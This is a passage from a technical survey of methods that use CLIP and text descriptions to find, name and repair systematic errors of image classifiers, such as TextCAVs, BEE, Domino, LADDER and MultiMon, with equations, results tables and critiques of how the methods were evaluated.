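The concept $a$ then becomes the vector $v_a = H(t_a)$. Its score for class $k$ is the directional derivative, the rate at which the class score rises as the features move in the direction of the concept:

$$S_k(a) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\text{score}_k(f(x)+\epsilon v_a) - \text{score}_k(f(x))}{\epsilon}$$

In general this depends on the image. But if only a linear layer lies between the features and the score, then

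$$\text{score}_k(f(x)+\epsilon v_a) - \text{score}_k(f(x)) = w_k \cdot \big(f(x)+\epsilon v_a\big) - w_k \cdot f(x) = \epsilon\, w_k \cdot v_a$$

The image's features cancel, so the score is $S_k(a) = w_k \cdot v_a$. Testing a new concept therefore requires only its text, although fitting $H$ and $G$ requires images. Features from an earlier layer would pass through nonlinear steps, so the derivative would vary from image to image.

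The modality gap causes little trouble here. If it is constant, it changes $w_k \cdot v_a$ by the same amount for every concept, so the ranking of concepts within a class stays the same.

An engineer reads the concepts with the highest scores, and any that should be unrelated to the class suggest a bug. Nicolson and colleagues planted a bug in a chest X-ray classifier. They removed every patient from its training data who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so all remaining patients with atelectasis had a device. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their score for atelectasis. Support devices were mentioned in 44 of the top 50 sentences, compared with 13 of the top 50 for a classifier trained on the full data.

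This is a clear result for one severe bias, but the 13 sentences from the standard classifier are harder to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues give three possible reasons for unexpected concepts: the classifier may use them, the conversion from CLIP may be imperfect, or the gradients may be noisy. They could not tell which applied. An engineer would have the same problem with an unfamiliar classifier if there were no clean classifier to compare it with.

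### TEXTER and the difference between visible and influential

Text-to-Concept describes everything the features contain, including parts of the image that don't affect the prediction. For a cat on a sofa, its best description was "cushions". *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* introduces TEXTER to filter these out:

1. Find the six neurons that contribute most to the predicted class.
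2. Generate an artificial picture, the concept image, that activates those neurons strongly.
3. Run the concept image through the classifier and map its features into CLIP's space, as Text-to-Concept does.
4. Rank about 130 candidate descriptions by their similarity to the result.

For the cat, TEXTER's description was "whisker spots". TEXTER can also help explain a known mistake. When a classifier classified a water snake as a stick insect, the descriptions included "slender antennae", which suggests that the classifier mistook twigs in the background for parts of an insect. TEXTER has no threshold for what counts as a bug, so a person has to decide whether a description is a bad reason for the classifier's prediction.

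ResNet-50 gave 83% of the concept images the same label as the original photograph, and a vision transformer did so for 99%. The evidence for the descriptions is weaker, because the main comparison scores each method's descriptions by their CLIP similarity to TEXTER's own concept images. TEXTER selects its descriptions to match those images, so we would expect it to score higher, as it did (0.227 against 0.207 for Text-to-Concept on ResNet-50).

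*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) measures a description's influence on the class score directly. The method finds the direction that makes the classifier's features more similar to the description, then checks whether moving them in that direction raises or lowers the score. The table shows how often the top description lowered the score of the class it was meant to explain.

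| Method | ResNet-18 | DINO ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random description | 83.0% | 78.7% |
| Text-to-Concept | 43.8% | 48.7% |
| TEXTER | 30.9% | 62.5% |
| FaithTrace | 3.7% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace comes from the same paper as this comparison, and it was bound to score highest because it picks the description with the greatest influence. The results for the other two methods are more informative. A description that fits an image well often has no positive effect on the prediction, and TEXTER's filtering helps on one network and hurts on the other.

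The high rate for random descriptions is odd, since the candidates were written to suit the class. The modality gap may explain it. Moving an image's features towards any text also moves them out of the region where image features lie, and this alone could lower the score.

### Sensitivity to a concept and errors in its presence

Even a perfect measure of a concept's influence would not show whether the classifier makes more mistakes when the concept is present. The invented two-feature bird classifier used earlier to illustrate repair with text shows why. Its shape feature is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and its background feature is 1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier predicts "waterbird" when the weighted sum of the two is positive. The concept "water" points along the background feature, $v = (0, 1)$.

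| Weights | Sensitivity to "water" | Score for a landbird on water | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$ | 2 | $-1 + 2 = 1$ | waterbird (wrong) |
| $(5, 2)$ | 2 | $-5 + 2 = -3$ | landbird (right) |

The two classifiers are equally sensitive to water, but only one misclassifies the landbird, because the other relies enough on shape to make up for a misleading background.

Errors can also increase without any sensitivity. Suppose fog shrinks the shape feature to a fifth of its value. This lowers the feature for waterbirds and raises it for landbirds, so the changes could cancel on average and leave fog's vector close to zero. Yet the classifier with weights $(5, 2)$ would give a landbird on water a score of $-1 + 2 = 1$ and misclassify it. A method that uses only the weights would miss the increase in errors, but the error gap could detect it if the proxy reproduces the effect of fog.

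Whether a sensitivity causes errors also depends on the images the classifier is used on. The biased X-ray classifier used support devices as a cue for atelectasis. This cue was useful on test data with the same bias, where the classifier reached an AUC of 0.81. (AUC is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it.) On ordinary test data, where the link between support devices and atelectasis no longer held, its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.73 for the standard classifier.

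### BEE

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents BEE, a method that looks for sensitivities first and then tests some of them for errors. BEE trains a linear classifier directly on CLIP's image vectors, so it needs no map between spaces. The weights for each class start as the text vector of the class name. Training then moves them towards whatever else helps to predict the class, which may include a background or an object that often appears with it.

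BEE takes candidate concepts from captions of the training images and uses a language model to remove those that name or define a class. It scores each remaining concept, with text vector $t_a$, for each class:

$$s_k(a) = w_k \cdot t_a - \min_{j}\, w_j \cdot t_a$$

If "bamboo" has similarity 0.25 to the landbird weights and 0.05 to the waterbird weights, its score is 0.20 for landbirds and zero for waterbirds. BEE sorts the scores for a class, smooths the resulting curve and sets a cutoff where the curve is furthest below a straight line between its ends. It treats concepts above the cutoff as spurious correlations the classifier has learned. The score is less selective with a thousand classes, because a concept similar to hundreds of them gets a high score for each if it is dissimilar to just one other class.

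On ImageNet, BEE linked firemen to "fire truck", reading a newspaper to "crossword" and shrimp to "American lobster". Păduraru and colleagues then generated 1,000 images for each of six prompts, checked by hand that the images matched the prompts, and ran the classifier on them.

| Prompt | Correct class | Class linked to the added concept |
|---|---|---|
| a peafowl | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| firemen and a peafowl | 5.3% | 93.4% |
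| a Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | 0.0% |
| the same dog in the lap of a man reading a newspaper | 0.9% | 36.6% |
| a Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| the same breed near shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | 37.2% |

A second object could cause errors in any classifier, but that alone would not lead it to label 93% of the peafowl images "fire truck". About half of the Bernese mountain dog images were classified as neither the dog nor the lobster, and some of those labels may simply describe the pasta. A control with an unrelated addition, such as a postman with a peafowl, would show how much of each drop the concept itself causes. Three chosen examples also can't be used to estimate how many of the concepts BEE lists lead to errors.

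The same images also caused errors in classifiers that have no connection to CLIP. With firemen in the picture, accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 30.1% for a ResNet-50 and to 55.9% for a large vision transformer, but only to 81.5% for Swin-B. Păduraru and colleagues conclude that such correlations come mostly from ImageNet. If so, an engineer could find candidate bugs with a classifier built on CLIP and test them on any other classifier trained on the same data.

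BEE also includes a test on subgroups entirely missing from the training images, which DrML's repair lacked. Păduraru and colleagues removed the bias-conflicting images and penalised the classifier whenever a listed concept was more similar to one class's weights than to another's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. Using random concepts raised it only to 46.6%, so most of the gain depended on choosing the right ones. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.6% to 10.4%, a change no larger than the variation between runs.

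### Whether a linear map is enough

Moayeri and colleagues found that a linear layer connects very different models surprisingly well. Jiang and colleagues, however, concluded that a linear map can't align CLIP with their classifiers, because their linear adapter missed the target's subgroup accuracies by 29 to 65 points. The experiments differ in at least four ways.

| Study | Direction | Target classifier | Images used to fit the map | Result |
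|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moayeri and colleagues | target to CLIP | general ImageNet models | up to 1.28 million | over 60% of variation explained in many cases |
| Hu and colleagues | target to CLIP | ResNet-18, only the final layer retrained | 21,000 | 79% of variation explained |
| Nicolson and colleagues | CLIP to target | ResNet-50 fine-tuned on X-rays | about 369,000 | 44 of the top 50 sentences name the planted bias |
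| Jiang and colleagues | CLIP to target | ResNet-18 fine-tuned on biased data | 4,795 to 162,770 | 29 to 65 points off on sentences |

Moayeri and colleagues tried mapping in both directions between CLIP and the classifier, and found that mapping from CLIP to the classifier worked less well. They suggest that CLIP's vectors are too short to predict the longer feature vectors of most classifiers. This can't explain LaVMD's failure, because the version of CLIP that Jiang and colleagues used has vectors of 1,024 numbers and a ResNet-18 has only 512 features. TextCAVs succeeded even though it mapped CLIP vectors of 512 numbers to classifier vectors of 2,048.

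Fine-tuning the target classifier on two classes may discard information and make its features depend on CLIP's vector in a more complicated way than a linear map can capture. None of these studies tested this directly by fitting the same map before and after fine-tuning. The X-ray classifier is partial evidence against it, because Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on five labels and a linear map still exposed its bias.

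**Amount of data.** Moayeri and colleagues found that about a fifth of ImageNet's training images was enough to train the linear adapter. The adapter failed on Waterbirds, which has far fewer images, but it also failed on CelebA, which has over 160,000.

**Measure of success.** LaVMD is tested on sentences, so a poor result could mean that the adapter fits images poorly or that it transfers poorly to text. Jiang and colleagues give no figure for the linear adapter on images, which would separate the two. Their measure also requires each sentence to get the correct label, whereas TextCAVs only has to rank concepts. With a linear adapter, LaVMD's score for a class is $w_k \cdot v$ plus a constant, where $v$ is the mapped sentence, so it is nearly the same quantity that TextCAVs ranks. If the constants favour one class too strongly, every sentence gets that class's label, even though the ranking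 of sentences within each class could still be right.

Poor training could produce this pattern. The linear adapter's figures are close to those of a proxy that labels every bird a landbird and every person dark-haired. Moayeri and colleagues report that rescaling the features before training was crucial, because some models' vectors vary so little that the fit is worse. Jiang and colleagues centred CLIP's vectors, which does not change their scale.

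A test that takes little compute could settle much of this. The linear map with the lowest squared error has an exact formula, so a researcher could compute it for LaVMD's classifiers without gradual training, then measure how well it works on images and on sentences separately. If it failed on images, Jiang and colleagues would be right about the spaces. If it failed only on sentences, the modality gap would be the more likely cause.

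## Methods that start from images

With DrML and LaVMD, an engineer chooses what to test before seeing any mistakes. With most other bug-finding methods, the engineer first runs the classifier on labelled images, then looks for something that the misclassified ones have in common and names it. Every error found this way happened on a real image, but these methods can only find failures that occur on the available images.

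### Clustering images together with their errors

Domino assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden groups, or slices. Slice $j$ contains a share $p_j$ of the images. It has a mean $\mu_j$ and a covariance $\Sigma_j$ in CLIP's space, a distribution $P_j$ of true labels and a distribution $\hat P_j$ of predicted labels. For images with CLIP vectors $z_i$, true labels $y_i$ and predictions $\hat y_i$, *Domino* chooses the slices that maximise

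$$\sum_i \log \sum_j p_j \, \mathcal{N}(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\, P_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\, \hat P_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution, and $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance. In an invented example, slice A contains waterbirds that the classifier mostly calls landbirds ($\hat P_A = 0.8$ for "landbird"), and slice B contains waterbirds it mostly gets right ($\hat P_B = 0.1$). The slices are the same size, and a waterbird misclassified as a landbird looks twice as typical of B as of A. With $\gamma = 0$, the model puts this bird in B with a probability of two thirds. With $\gamma = 1$, the weights are $1 \times 0.8$ for A and $2 \times 0.1$ for B, so the model puts it in A with a probability of 80%.

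Domino names a slice by taking the average CLIP vector of the slice's images, subtracting the average vector of the slice's most common class, and picking the phrase whose text vector has the largest dot product with the difference. For a slice of birds photographed with bamboo, the subtraction is meant to remove "bird" and leave "bamboo". As with TextCAVs, a constant modality gap doesn't affect the ranking of phrases.

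Domino needs labelled images and the classifier's predictions on them, but not the classifier's features or weights. Unlike LaVMD, it would therefore work on a classifier offered only as an online service.

*Domino* tests methods separately on failures caused by rare subclasses, spurious correlations, and wrong labels in the training data. On natural images with rare or mislabelled slices, the mixture model had a Precision@10 of 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. On spurious correlations, it did worse than a baseline that only sorts images by true and predicted label.

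Judging by the accuracies of LaVMD's first-version classifiers, the simple baseline of sorting images by label and prediction works on some datasets but not others. In a test set with equal numbers of waterbirds on land and on water, about 91% of the waterbirds that the classifier misclassifies as landbirds would be on land, so sorting is almost enough to isolate the failure. On CelebA, only about 21% of the blond people that the classifier misclassifies as dark-haired would be men, because blond women are so much more numerous. The engineer then needs a method that separates images by content.

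When the errors were simulated, grouping images by CLIP's vectors gave a Precision@10 nine points higher than using vectors from BiT, a vision model trained without text. With classifiers that had actually been trained, there was no difference. CLIP's main advantage is that it can also name the groups. For spurious correlations, Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first in 41% of cases and among the top ten in 55%.

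### One direction of failure per class

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a single direction per class instead of clusters. They take the CLIP vectors $x_i$ of the class's validation images and train a linear support vector machine to separate the images that the classifier got right ($s_i = 1$) from those it got wrong ($s_i = -1$). A support vector machine looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups, usually by minimising

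$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - s_i(u \cdot x_i + b)\big)$$

The constant $C$ sets the penalty for images on the wrong side of the margin. The vector $u$ points from failures towards successes. Images with the lowest values of $u \cdot x + b$ look most like the classifier's failures, and phrases that match the direction $-u$ describe them.

The method suits a class that fails in one way. *GH-ESD* reports that its Precision@10 is 0.90 on Waterbirds, where each class has one failing background, but 0.19 on NICO++, where each class has five. The low score may come from having only one direction per class. One direction gives one ranking of the images, and the shares of the top ten that belong to each of the five backgrounds can add up to at most 1, so their average can't exceed 0.20. A score of 0.19 would then be close to the maximum for a method with one direction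 per class, but the method would still be no use to an engineer who needs to find all five backgrounds.

### Exaggerating the bias before clustering

FACTS, the method of Yenamandra and colleagues, first trains a network with a heavy penalty on large weights. The penalty favours simple solutions, and the simplest is often to rely on the shortcut, so the network becomes more biased. Sagawa and colleagues saw a similar effect on CelebA. The increased bias pushes images where the shortcut predicts the right label (bias-aligned) further from those where it doesn't (bias-conflicting), which makes the bias-conflicting images easier to cluster.

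FACTS needs the training data and a new training run. The network it trains is an exaggerated version of the engineer's classifier, and it may rely on the background even if the original doesn't. The engineer therefore has to measure the original classifier's accuracy on each cluster before calling it a bug.

FACTS works slightly better when the correlation is stronger. Its Precision@10 on NICO++ rises from 0.56 when 75% of the images follow the correlation to 0.62 when 95% do, according to *GH-ESD*.

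### Keywords from captions

Bias-to-Text, or B2T, starts with words instead of clusters. A captioning model describes the misclassified images, and a keyword extractor picks out the terms that characterise those captions. To check a keyword $a$, B2T compares its CLIP vector $t_a$ with the misclassified and the correctly classified images:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{wrong}}} E_I(x)\cdot t_a \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{correct}}} E_I(x)\cdot t_a$$

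"Bamboo" scores high for waterbirds because many of the misclassified ones stand in front of bamboo. The score is the dot product of $t_a$ with the difference between two average image embeddings, so it has the same form as Domino's naming step.

B2T's captions describe images the classifier got wrong, which gives it an advantage over a language model that has no access to images. But a captioner may leave out the attribute that matters, and a keyword can't express a relation between two objects. *GH-ESD* reports a Precision@10 for B2T of 0.92 on Waterbirds and 0.64 on CelebA. One possible reason for the lower CelebA score is that captions of portraits mention hair and clothes more consistently than the attribute behind the errors.

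### From sentences to hypotheses

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, replace the keyword step with a language model that reads whole sentences. The method works on one class at a time:

1. Map the classifier's features into CLIP's space with an affine map $\pi$, fitted as in Text-to-Concept.
2. Average the mapped features of the correctly classified images and of the misclassified ones, and take the difference $\Delta$ (correct minus misclassified).
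3. From a collection of captions or medical reports, retrieve the sentences whose text vectors have the largest dot product with $\Delta$. LADDER uses 200 sentences for natural images and 100 for medical ones.
4. Give these sentences to a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, and ask which attributes the classifier depends on. For each hypothesis the model also writes five test sentences.
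5. Average the vectors of the five sentences, and score every image of the class by the dot product of this average with the image's mapped features.
6. Call the images below a threshold the group that lacks the attribute. If their error rate exceeds that of the class by at least 10%, the group is an error slice.

For waterbirds, the retrieved sentences included "a duck swimming in the ocean with a blue sky and clouds", and the hypotheses included oceans, lakes and boats. The prompt never contains the dataset's name or words such as "water", "gender" or "tube", which could reveal the answer.

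LADDER identifies attributes that are present in correctly classified images but missing from misclassified ones, whereas LaVMD identifies attributes present in the misclassified images. This makes little difference on Waterbirds, where every bird not shown on water is shown on land. On NICO++, the description "mammals without rocks" covers five failing contexts, so it doesn't identify the worst one.

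Whole sentences can capture relations that keywords miss. Ghosh and colleagues pasted a yellow and a red box into bird pictures, with the yellow box to the left of the red one in 95% of the training images of one class. The language model used captions that described the boxes to propose their relative position as a cause of the errors. The language model is also cheap to run because it processes only text. GPT-4o cost $2.51 for all six datasets.

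### Whether LADDER's test can fail

Ghosh and colleagues report large differences in accuracy between images with and without the proposed attributes. Accuracy was 97.3% on the waterbirds that LADDER counted as flying and 68.6% on the others. On chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), it was about 98% on images counted as showing a chest tube and 31% on the rest. Doctors treat pneumothorax with these tubes, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease.

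These figures are weaker evidence than they look. LADDER retrieves a sentence with vector $t$ because $\Delta \cdot t$ is large, and

$$\Delta \cdot t = \text{average score of correct images} - \text{average score of misclassified images}$$

The sentences are selected because they give misclassified images low scores. The test sentences are new, but they describe the same attributes, and step 5 scores images with the classifier's own features. The group with low scores will therefore tend to contain more errors even if the attribute is unrelated to the errors.

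Suppose a classifier fails on blurred photographs of ducks on the sea. Blur weakens the features, so the mapped vectors of these images score 0.20 for "ocean", while those of sharp images score 0.30. With a threshold of 0.25, LADDER would put the blurred photographs in the "no ocean" group and find a high error rate there. The engineer would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on water to recognize ducks, when blur caused the errors.

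The X-ray results are consistent with some distortion of this kind. Ghosh and colleagues report that the classifier is 60.3% accurate on pneumothorax patients annotated as having no chest tube, about twice its 31% accuracy on LADDER's own "no tube" group. The bias is real, but LADDER's group seems to also include errors from other causes. Scoring the images with CLIP's image encoder instead of the classifier's features would make the test more independent.

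For mammograms, Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model patient records and image-file headers instead of captions. The model's output included age as a possible cause of errors, and accuracy did differ by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. This test avoids the selection problem because the groups came from recorded ages. The failure would be hard to find with CLIP-based text probes, which couldn't detect one caused by a file-header setting that leaves no visible trace.

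One table of ImageNet results probably contains a copying mistake. It lists "black ant" among the biases for the class "horizontal bar", a piece of gymnastics equipment, with accuracies of 73.8% when present and 63.5% when absent. The table for the class "ant" has almost the same values (73.1% and 63.8%).

### LADDER's repairs and a second opinion

LADDER also uses its scores to repair the classifier. For each hypothesis, it labels the validation images as having or lacking the hypothesized attribute, builds a balanced set from those labels, and retrains a separate copy of the final layer on that set. For a new image, LADDER uses the layer whose hypothesis matches the image best. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. On the medical datasets, the worst group is patients with the disease but without the supposed shortcut.

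| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NIH X-rays | RSNA mammograms | VinDr mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 69.8 | 45.6 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 67.1 |
| DFR | 88.2 | 87.1 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| LADDER | 91.4 | 88.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 82.5 |

DFR retrains the final layer on a validation set balanced with true subgroup labels. Without using such labels, LADDER did better than DFR on every dataset. LADDER's lead over group DRO on CelebA is within the variation between runs. Its lead on VinDr is 15 points, but the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.0 for all the medical results in this table, so readers can't judge chance variation.

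The mammogram results also differ from the others because the supposed shortcut, calcification, is a real sign of breast cancer. A classifier that uses it may therefore not have a spurious correlation. The mammogram sentences came from templates covering a fixed list of findings, such as masses and calcifications. This list resembles the predefined attribute lists that Ghosh and colleagues criticise in other methods.

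Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER beat Domino and FACTS in all their experiments. *GH-ESD* contradicts this on the two standard datasets, reporting a Precision@10 for LADDER of 0.86 on Waterbirds and 0.85 on CelebA, compared with 1.00 and 0.90 for both Domino and FACTS. Both comparisons come from researchers promoting their own method, so neither is neutral. The two papers agree more closely on repair. *GH-ESD* measured a worst-group accuracy for LADDER of 89.6% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA, within two points of the figures Ghosh and colleagues reported.

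In the same comparison, a repair based on FACTS's slices reached only 60.0% on CelebA, despite the Precision@10 of 0.90. High precision in the top ten images evidently doesn't guarantee that the rest of the slice is good enough to train on.

### Making the missing images

A text-to-image model can produce images that test a classifier for failures no collected image shows. DrML's diffusion baseline covered only a fixed list of subgroups, but other researchers have used generated images to search for failures.

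Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models Using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, start with nothing but a class name:

1. Generate many images of the class and run the classifier on them.
2. Cluster the misclassified images and have a captioning model describe each cluster.
3. Generate new images from each description.
4. Check whether the classifier fails on the new images more often than on ordinary images of the class.

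The new images in step 3 guard against the selection problem in LADDER's test. A cluster of errors will always have a high error rate, but if a description fits that cluster only by chance, the classifier should not have a high error rate on new images that match the description.

This search depends on what the generator produces from a class name alone, which will mostly be typical scenes. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAttack, which instead searches systematically through descriptions of subgroups. The number of descriptions grows quickly as attributes are added. Five attributes, such as colour, viewpoint, weather, place and time of day, with four values each make $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations per class.

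PromptAttack handles this with combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering that covers all small combinations of values instead of all full descriptions. In the example, 16 well-chosen prompts include every pair of values at least once. A classifier that fails on red cars in snow would therefore be tested on a red car in snow, but the prompts might miss a failure that also required darkness. LaVMD does not guarantee that even every pair is covered.

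Both methods assume that the generated picture shows what the prompt describes. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 5%, but 10% of the generated pictures don't contain the object in the prompt. If the classifier labels those pictures correctly, each one counts as an error, and the measured error rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1 = 14.5\%$$

Comparing with a plain prompt removes this effect only if mismatches are equally common for both prompts. Mismatches are probably more common for unusual combinations, which are the ones the engineer wants to test. Păduraru and colleagues avoided the problem by checking their generated images by hand, but that is slow for thousands of prompts.

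### Testing hypotheses for a trend

*GH-ESD* looks for failures of object detectors, which draw a box around each object, as well as of classifiers. A language model first lists situations that are likely to be difficult, such as "bicycle at night". More hypotheses come from descriptions of a sample of the actual images. A vision-language model then looks at each object and answers whether it fits a hypothesis $h$. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers, the match is

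$$c^{(h)} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If a hypothesis correctly identifies a cause of errors, objects that match it better should produce more errors. The method therefore keeps objects with a match score above 0.5, sorts them, slides a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

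The idea is good, but the threshold is lenient. Suppose a window has five objects, the suggested minimum, with matches of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the detector is wrong only on the last one, the slope is 2.0, ten times the threshold. A single error can therefore be enough to pass, and choosing the steepest of many windows makes a chance pass more likely. The paper also tests a stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and statistical significance. It did about as well (an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77) and remained stable under a correction for testing many hypotheses, so an engineer has little reason to prefer the slope.

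*GH-ESD* reports a Precision@10 of 0.73 on its benchmark of detector failures labelled by experts. The best competitor, HiBug2, which searches for combinations of tags, reached 0.63. Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge alone scored 0.62, and hypotheses from the images alone scored 0.21. These results support LaVMD's premise that a language model can propose useful tests without seeing the data. However, the benchmark may favour such hypotheses because the experts defined its failures as difficulties that can be described in words, such as a dumpster that looks like a truck.

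The benchmark is also easier than real use because it replaces the detectors' predictions on all other objects with the correct answers, so errors outside the labelled failures can't affect the results. *GH-ESD* reports a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.90 in a separate check of whether the hypotheses matched the true failures in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had helped write the hypotheses, also judged the matches.

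The repair experiment is more persuasive. The researchers found that the model failed on bicycles partly hidden by a person, so they gave similar training images more weight. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, rose from 27.2 to 33.6 on bicycles, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training on bicycle images.

### Clusters of dogs and military vehicles

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested an updated form of Domino on data without a planted spurious correlation. They subtracted each class's average vector from its image vectors, so that the vectors mostly described the surroundings, and then clustered them. GPT-5 mini described the similarities among ten images from each cluster in up to five words.

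One test used a dog-breed classifier that was right on 90% of 887 test images. The method found nine clusters, with descriptions such as "snow" and "indoor, lying". It left 53% of the images unassigned, and the reported accuracies imply that about half of the classifier's errors were on those images. Only one cluster had clearly lower accuracy, at 71%. It had 14 images with cluttered backgrounds and low resolution. The classifier got four of them wrong, compared with the one or two expected from its overall accuracy, which could easily happen by chance in one of nine clusters.

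Artificial damage was easier to find. Alblas and colleagues added blur, rain, snow, black bars or a blacked-out slice to every image, and accuracy fell to 38%. The method sorted the images into three clusters that largely matched the kind of damage, although it merged rain with snow and blur with the blacked-out slice. Starting from images is useful here because language models may leave out such photographic problems when they describe a class.

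The method did much worse on 289 pictures of military vehicles from three videos. The clusters mostly matched the videos, but the engineer could have learned which video each picture came from by looking at the file names. One cluster had an accuracy of only 44% and came almost entirely from a low-quality video, but the engineer couldn't have learned why the accuracy was low from the cluster's description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting".

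The subtraction step explains part of the difference. It works if each class appears in varied surroundings, because the surroundings then average out. If one type of vehicle appears only in snow, the class average includes the snow, and subtracting that average removes the attribute the engineer is looking for. Alblas and colleagues conclude that such methods can help a human analyst but can't yet replace one.

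### Misses and false alarms

The three ways of testing a classifier fail differently:

| Test | What it needs | What it misses | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | labelled images that include the failure | failures that are rare or absent in the data | the group is real but its name is wrong |
| Sentences through a text proxy | the target's features and final layer, and unlabelled images | failures that no test sentence describes | it reports errors that no image shows |
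| Generated images | a text-to-image model and the classifier's predictions | failures outside the prompts or beyond the generator's ability | the picture doesn't match the prompt |

The main obstacle to using real images is that some subgroups are rare. If a subgroup makes up one in 10,000 pictures, a validation set of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it. If the classifier fails on half of the subgroup, collecting ten failures would take about 200,000 labelled pictures. Using sentences instead avoids the need to collect these pictures, but a predicted failure may not exist, as with DrML's pink triangles.

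An engineer can combine the methods so that one catches the errors of another. For example, the engineer can use sentences to find candidates with little effort, then generate a few images, check them by eye, and test whether the real classifier fails on them. Real photographs are the best final test wherever they exist, provided that the engineer relies on a person's judgment or a separate record to identify which of them have the attribute. A test that uses the classifier's own features for this, as LADDER does, can confirm a wrong explanation.

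## What CLIP misreads and what words cannot name

A text-based test works only if CLIP represents a sentence the way the engineer meant it and CLIP's vectors keep the details that affect the classifier's output. Otherwise the test can report a failure that doesn't exist, miss a real one, or describe a real one incorrectly.

### Sentences with nearly the same vector

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, built MultiMon, a system that looks for sentences with different meanings but similar CLIP vectors:

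1. Compare all pairs of sentences in a collection of captions. Keep the 150 pairs with the highest cosine similarity in CLIP, provided that a separate language encoder rates their meanings as different (a similarity below 0.7).
2. Ask GPT-4 what general kinds of mistake the 150 pairs show.
3. Ask GPT-4 to write 82 new pairs for each kind. A pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88.

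MultiMon found 14 kinds, including negation, quantifiers such as "few" and "many", numbers, tense, spatial relations, attributes such as colour, swapped roles ("the cat chases the dog") and the gender or age of a person. For 12 of the 14, at least half of the new pairs were successes. When the researchers left out the 150 pairs, the language models produced only two of the 14 kinds, so the list doesn't come only from the models' general knowledge about language.

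If two sentences have the same vector, the text proxy has to give them the same label. Suppose a classifier recognises a single duck but not a flock. If "a duck" and "many ducks" have the same vector, the test will miss this failure.

A classifier may still be able to separate two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.88, since at length 1 they are $\sqrt{2(1-0.88)} \approx 0.49$ apart. This happened with gender, which is on MultiMon's list. After Jiang and colleagues centred or fully normalised the vectors, LaVMD's text proxy was 41 to 54 points less accurate on blond men than on blond women. MultiMon's list is therefore better treated as a set of contrasts to check than as proof that CLIP lacks the information.

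Tong and colleagues also tested image generators that rely on CLIP's text encoder. For 80% of MultiMon's pairs, at least one of the two sentences produced a wrong image, compared with about 20% of baseline pairs. But CLIP can't be the only cause, because when they gave 27 of their published examples to two generators with other text encoders, about 70% still failed.

LaVMD's short probe texts, such as "a photo of water and landbird", avoid most of these problems because they contain no negations or relations. Longer descriptions would be more prone to them. If CLIP gives "a blond man behind a dark-haired woman" nearly the same vector as "a dark-haired man behind a blond woman", a failure on blond men could show up under the description of blond women, or be hidden in the average of the two.

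### Failures caused by something missing

Negation matters most when a classifier fails because something is absent. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, looked for such failures in CLIP itself. They ran an object detector on ImageNet pictures and compared CLIP's accuracy on a class with and without each detected object $s$:

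$$\delta(s) = \text{accuracy}(s \text{ present}) - \text{accuracy}(s \text{ absent})$$

They list these examples for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP:

| Class | Object | Accuracy lost without the object (points) |
|---|---|---|
| baby pacifier | baby | 62.1 |
| can opener | can | 45.2 |
| eraser | hand | 18.5 |
| whistle | ring | 15.2 |
| pencil sharpener | pencil | 8.4 |

The failing subgroup in the first row is pacifiers without a baby. An engineer testing directly for this failure would write "a photo of a pacifier without a baby". CLIP may embed that phrase close to "a photo of a pacifier with a baby", and the test would then miss the failure.

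The error gap offers a way around negation. If the classifier relies on the baby, adding "baby" to the sentence should lower the error rate and give a negative gap. LaVMD keeps only the attributes with the largest positive gaps, so the engineer would also have to check the most negative ones. Even this may not work for three of the five rows ("baby pacifier", "can opener" and "pencil sharpener"), because the plain sentence already contains the object's name as part of the class name.

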